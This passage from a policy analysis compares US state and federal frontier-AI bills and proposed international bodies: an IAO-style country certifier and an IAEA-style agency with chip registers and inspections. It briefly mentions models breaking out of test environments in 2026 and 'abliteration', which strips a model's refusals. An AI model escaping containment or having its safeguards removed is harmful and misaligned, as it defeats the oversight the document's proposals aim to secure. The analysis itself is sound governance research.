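A California bill would place safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced AI models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Resident auditors could notice a rushed launch or a powerful internal model that a yearly visitor would miss. But auditors who work with a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook, so rotating auditors regularly, as ARI suggests, would be useful.

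The shutdown power would be the largest change. The attorney general can now seek money after a violation, but under the recommendation the state could order a dangerous model taken offline immediately. Developers would also need verified procedures for shutting their models down, so that they could carry out such an order. Whether the state could use this power to delay the launch in the biological-risk case would depend on how lawmakers defined an emergency and whether an unreleased model could cause one.

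California has more leverage than most states because, by Newsom's count, 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are based there. The proposal for baseline standards covers every AI company, but SB 53 deliberately exempts small ones, so lawmakers would need to match the duties to the risk.

The cap on recursive self-improvement is the hardest proposal to put into law, because there is no accepted test for recursive self-improvement and engineers already use AI for much of their programming. A cap on the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research would be easier to check, but a company could meet it and still make rapid progress with a more efficient model. Reports like those ARI proposes would give the state some evidence before it set a limit.

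### What a federal law would have to settle

The leading federal measures of late 2026 include a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. That draft appeared in June, the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. Lehane called the draft a productive step and many of its provisions thoughtful. A federal law would have to specify who tests the models, whether anyone can stop a release, and which state rules remain in force. ARI's plan and the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October differ greatly on these points.

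ARI would have government examiners test every covered developer from the start. A developer would be covered if it had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic's draft would instead rely on private evaluators that certify themselves.

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to win in court before stopping a model. ARI's version would let named senior officials immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In the biological-risk case, officials could stop the launch that day under ARI's version, but the government would then find it as hard to prove imminent harm as under Anthropic's draft.

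ARI expects officials to use this emergency power rarely, because each developer's framework would already have to state when the company must stop. If the regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to pause until they resolved the dispute. This pause requirement could hold back more models than the emergency power would. It would also need a deadline, as CAISI's reviews would under OpenAI's plan.

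ARI would let a developer satisfy a state rule by following a federal one, but only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. If federal law required incident reports within 48 hours, a company that met that deadline would also satisfy New York's 72-hour rule. If the federal deadline were 15 days, New York's rule would still apply. OpenAI's plan would displace all state rules on frontier safety, so it would remove the 72-hour deadline in both cases.

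All three state acts already allow officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits, so a federal law without them would not release developers from the Illinois law.

### The dispute over state-by-state rules

The usual objection to state laws is that 50 states could produce 50 sets of rules. Lehane expects such a patchwork to be costly for small companies, hard to enforce and confusing for consumers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an emerging patchwork and notes that the Trump administration opposes state AI laws.

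The three acts differ only modestly so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that they share a core template, which amounts to a common model for the country. A developer can write one framework, publish one report for each model and send every incident report within 72 hours. The $500 million threshold exempts small companies from most of the duties. California and Illinois also prevent their cities from adding their own rules on frontier models.

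That reply will be weaker if California adopts the November recommendations. A developer might then face mandatory testing and shutdown orders in one state and only disclosure duties in the others. Newsom responds that Congress should adopt California's framework, or at least treat it as a minimum. ARI would likewise let states go further than federal law, so its plan would reduce duplicate paperwork but would not guarantee a single national rule.

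OpenAI argues that only the federal government has the necessary classified intelligence. This is a weak objection to the existing acts, since officials don't need classified information to see that a company missed a reporting deadline. It is a much stronger objection to letting a state decide whether a model is dangerous enough to shut down. California could use independent testers for the technical work, but it would still need federal help to learn what foreign spies or terrorist groups were trying to do with the model.

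## Proposals for an international body

California can regulate developers that do business there, and Congress could do so nationally, but neither can do much about a company that trains a dangerous model abroad and publishes it for anyone to download. Altman's forum would agree on common standards, but he did not say who would punish a developer that ignored them. Two academic proposals include ways to enforce standards. One would have an international organisation certify countries that regulate AI adequately, and certified countries would restrict trade with the rest. The other would have an international agency inspect AI projects, and countries that failed its checks would lose access to advanced chips.

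Neither proposed body exists. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI, but with fewer powers than either proposed body would have.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would leave military AI alone. It would work in five steps:

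1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI, with advice from companies and researchers.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The IAIO examines the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
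5. A country that stops enforcing the standards loses its certificate and faces the same restrictions.

The paper sketches possible national rules. A developer would need a licence for itself and for each large model, and the data centre would need its own. The model licence might apply above 10^24 training operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and the developer would have to describe its plans before training began. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not rent them to an unlicensed company, so a developer could train a large model in secret only if a data centre also broke the law.

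If a model failed a biological-risk test two weeks before launch, the national regulator could refuse permission to deploy it. The IAIO would normally never see the model. If the regulator allowed the launch anyway, the IAIO could threaten to withdraw the whole country's certificate, but it might hesitate to use such a heavy penalty over a single model.

Countries also hesitate to punish each other. A government that bans another country's AI products deprives its own hospitals and banks of them, so it would rather let others impose the ban. To address this, Trager and colleagues propose certifying only countries that impose the trade restrictions. A country that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk losing access to every certified market. They admit that governments would find this stricter version harder to accept, and that it might collapse if one of the largest markets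 left.

Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies. The home government would still impose any penalty but would not have to build its own technical agency. This could matter a great deal to the middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied.

### An agency that inspects

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency (IAIA) modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA sets safeguards, checks that countries follow them and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The IAIA would have the same three tasks for AI. Its help would include skills and computing power for poorer countries, to give them a reason to accept the safeguards and checks.

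The agency would grow out of the national testing institutes in five phases:

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. First evaluations | National institutes test the leading models and share what they find |
| 2. A working network | The institutes exchange data, run joint tests and divide up research |
| 3. Common safeguards | Governments agree at AI summits on risk thresholds and the response to each; a permanent secretariat follows up |
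| 4. Monitoring | The agency compares what companies do with what they promised, and tries out remote checks on chips |
| 5. Inspections | Auditors visit the largest data centres, perhaps examining only randomly chosen chips |

The remote checks in phase 4 could use mathematical puzzles. An auditor would send one to a randomly chosen chip, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run would not return a solution in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

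Belfield would back the agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the treaty that restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the agency's safeguards. They would first give each chip an identity number and record its owner in a register, which could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Later, they could check roughly where a chip was by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender.

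Chips give the agreement unusual leverage because companies can't stockpile them for long, and a developer that stops receiving new generations soon falls behind. The supply chain is also narrow. Belfield points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls, while only one to three companies carry out each of many steps in making an AI chip.

The scheme assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms removed that need. The lag of only four months between closed and open-weight models is a reason for concern, because some of the developers close behind the leaders may have far fewer chips.

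In both designs, a national regulator does most of the daily work. Belfield's agency could eventually send its own staff into a data centre, whereas the IAIO would enter one only if the home government invited it.

### How aviation and nuclear enforcement work

Trager and colleagues borrow mainly from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, and from similar bodies for shipping and money laundering. ICAO and the IAEA have very different powers:

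| | ICAO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| What it may inspect | A government's aviation laws, staff and safety oversight; it does not license airlines | Nuclear material and declared sites; also some undeclared places, if the country has accepted an additional agreement |
| Who decides on a breach | ICAO can identify a "significant safety concern"; each country then decides how to respond | A board of 35 countries, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council |
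| What can follow | Other countries restrict the airlines of the country at fault | The board can withdraw technical help; the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force |

Thailand shows the aviation system working. In June 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the American regulator, the FAA, downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand replaced its regulator and made its airlines qualify again for international flights. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, though the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025.

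Help from other countries matters as well as threats. After a 2016 ICAO audit raised a concern about Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials until they had resolved it. Even so, the EU kept Kyrgyz airlines on its own list of banned carriers for years. ICAO findings influence national regulators, but the regulators make their own decisions.

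The system failed with Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions required foreign leasing companies to take back hundreds of aircraft from Russian airlines. Russia put many of them on its own register while they were still registered abroad, which international aviation law forbids. ICAO raised a significant safety concern, but Europe and North America had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, so other countries had little left to threaten Russia with. Russia went on using the aircraft at home and on routes to friendly countries.

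During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors access to any site in the country, and they found and dismantled the programme. That success followed a military defeat and depended on a near-total trade embargo, conditions that nobody proposes for AI.

North Korea shows what happens when inspectors detect a problem and no penalties follow. In 1992, samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, withdrew from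 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, 14 years after the inspectors had detected the problem.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers need only accept inspections they volunteer for. An AI agency that made the same exception for its most advanced members could not require inspections in the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

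### What the leaders asked for in September

After models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organised the September appeal, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it when it appeared on 21 September, and a twenty-first country had joined when the Dutch government published it the next day. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

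They asked companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access. They also asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. Finally, they asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models crossed certain capability thresholds.

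The leaders addressed the first request to companies, although only governments can require a test by law. Most of the signatories could have promised to pass such a law at home but did not. The possible institution would also have much less power than the IAEA. It could help countries verify compliance and call a meeting, but the text does not mention inspections or penalties such as trade restrictions.

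The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). France, Japan and the UK later accepted a related text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November, but the United States, China and India did not.

The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also committed to having a way to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which most product rules don't cover.

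The declaration is weaker on testing than the September call. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. As for a new institution, the signatories see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help.

### The institutions that exist now

The network of national testing institutes is the closest existing body to Belfield's proposed agency. Its members test leading models and have finished their first shared guidance, so they have completed his first phase and much of the second. Belfield argues that such guidance becomes a real standard once governments build it into national regulation, which they have hardly begun to do. The Paris signatories want the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to make results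 easier to compare across countries.

Some cooperation is bilateral. In November Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing testing methods between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

The UN has a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a scientific panel with 40 members. The forum first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), this was the first dedicated UN meeting on AI governance open to every member. The panel presented its first annual report there. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, the panel's central warning was that policymakers need evidence,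 but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The United States took part in the meeting at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

Neither UN body can test a model or make a rule. The panel could still help governments agree on the danger, which is one of the conditions for a stronger body. Critics of the nuclear comparison say that governments broadly agreed about nuclear risk when they founded the IAEA in 1957, but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that independent evaluations can supply the evidence. Governments may find it harder to dismiss that evidence as American or Chinese if the panel is drawn from every region.

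China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit that November. Chinese officials said the organisation would help countries cooperate on innovation, coordinate their rules and close the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI.

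The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which the Chinese government published on the day of Li's speech, also calls for systems to test and assess AI risks, sharing of information about threats, and common technical standards through bodies such as ISO and IEC. It treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI. This overlaps with much of what the September signatories want, and the offer of technology is similar to the IAEA's third task. But the plan gives no international body the power to inspect a Chinese developer or restrict trade with a country that breaks the rules.

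The United States and China have occasionally signed the same text. Both were among the 86 countries that signed a statement on "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI after the New Delhi summit. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* notes that the statement contains no binding commitments.

### How far a market ban reaches

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. How well a trade ban would work for AI depends on where a developer earns its money.

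Suppose three developers are based in a country without a certificate. Meeting the international standards would cost each of them $300 million a year in testing and delayed releases.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Share from certified countries | Yearly loss from a ban | Better off complying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter | $10 billion | 40% | $4 billion | Yes, by $3.7 billion |
| Home-market company | $10 billion | 2% | $200 million | No, it would lose another $100 million |
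| Open-weight developer that sells support services | $500 million | 10% | $50 million | No, it would lose another $250 million |

The exporter has a strong reason to comply but can't get certified on its own, because the IAIO certifies countries. Even if it passed every test, it could lose its foreign customers unless it persuaded its government to regulate or moved abroad. The IAIO could instead certify careful companies in uncertified countries, but this would give their governments less reason to improve. Trager and colleagues raise a similar concern about inspecting individual foreign companies.

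The home-market company would lose less from an import ban than from complying. This is roughly Russia's position in aviation. Withholding chips could still hurt the company, unless it can buy good enough chips at home or smuggle them in. China is the most important case. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, changing the terms several times, but Chinese companies have still produced the best open-weight models. A threat to cut off chips is weaker against a country that has spent years preparing for it. Belfield's agreement would at least offer China something in return, because a country that proved it was following the safeguards could buy chips again.

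For the open-weight developer, timing matters more than money. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and downloads in a little over an hour on a fast office connection. If a certified country banned the model the next day, it could stop cloud companies from hosting it and hospitals from buying products built on it, but it could not remove the copies people had already made. Chip controls would not help much either, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

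Those copies are also easier to misuse. The Paris signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of altering a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they don't propose a rule. An international body could affect such a model only before publication, by requiring its home country to test it, which wouldn't work if that country refused to join.

The ban would also hurt the countries that impose it. If the United States stayed outside the scheme, certified countries would have to give up most of the leading models. They are unlikely to do that, and governments have so far pushed for more access to American models. In June, days after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer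 ties on AI* (2026).

Belfield's plan also depends on American participation, because Nvidia designs the leading chips. Other countries have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies other essential equipment. Both governments signed the Paris Declaration. But withholding equipment from America's suppliers would start a serious dispute with an ally, and no signatory has suggested it.

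Banning a single model would be more practical, and the EU can already demand a model's withdrawal under the AI Act. A group of countries that applied the same test and acted together would put more of a developer's revenue at risk than the EU can alone. They could start without a new international organisation, but they would have to share their test results with one another.

### Sovereignty and secrecy

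Governments may not want foreigners to judge their laws or enter their data centres. The IAIO would ask less of them, since each country would choose how to meet the standards and would punish its own companies. This would make countries more willing to join, but it would also make the IAIO easier to deceive. ICAO can confirm that a country has trained inspectors and sound laws, yet the FAA had both when it approved the 737 MAX. Trager and colleagues would therefore have the IAIO assess results as well as laws, as the international body on money laundering does.

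Poorer countries have a different complaint, which is that a chip agreement could look as unfair as the nuclear treaty, which lets five countries keep weapons that it denies to everyone else. Belfield expects objections from large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if they lack adequate rules of their own. He proposes sharing the benefits of AI and letting any country regain access by complying. Trager and colleagues would also reserve places on the IAIO's board for countries without frontier developers.

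Secrecy may be harder to resolve. An inspector who learns how a company trains its models could pass the method to a rival government, and some states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear technology in this way. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared exposing trade secrets.

Keeping inspections national, as the IAIO would, avoids much of this risk. But a good standard can reveal a secret. Suppose a company finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. The IAIO should then lower its threshold from 10^24 operations to 10^23, but every other country could infer from the change that someone had made the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could accept a recommended standard without hearing the reasons for it, or restrict sensitive briefings to a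 few trusted staff, as the IAEA does with intelligence from its members. They concede that governments will sometimes still refuse to share what they know.

Belfield's random checks on chips would reveal less than a full inspection, but would also prove less. An auditor might confirm that a data centre had declared all its training runs without learning whether any of the resulting models was dangerous, so somebody would still have to test the models.

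### American and Chinese refusal

Trump rejects global governance of AI. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Støre says he hears Trump saying only that the United States must beat China. China supports an international organisation but has not offered to let one inspect its developers. Each country also has reason to suspect that the other would use inspectors as spies.

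Both designs could start with fewer countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that like-minded countries could begin and admit others later. Belfield thought in 2024 that the most likely agency would consist of American allies, without China. He did not plan for a group without America, but one began to form in September. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms, which would face the same problem.

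A group without the United States or China could still agree on tests, pool its incident reports and set conditions for selling AI to its members' citizens. It couldn't see inside American or Chinese data centres. The exchange of incident reports that US and Chinese officials discussed in September may be the more promising way to learn what happens there. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union long refused on-site inspections, so its first arms agreements with the United States relied on satellites and other methods that needed no permission. Satellites can spot a large data centre and its power supply, but they can't show what is being trained there.

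### Slowness

The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not agree on standard terms for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. It gained wider rights to look for undeclared sites only in 1997, after it had failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme. ICAO dates from the 1940s and began compulsory safety audits of its members in 1999. Even Thailand's fairly quick recovery from a failed audit took 28 months, seven times the average lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

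Belfield accepts that his institutions might take years or decades, but argues that each phase is useful before the next begins. The institutes' shared guidance supports this, since it can improve national tests now. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to move faster by agreeing on the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit and setting detailed standards later. World leaders have held several AI summits since then without agreeing on such a structure. A small group of governments could still adopt that timetable, because the IAIO would need only national laws that recognise its certificates, not a treaty.
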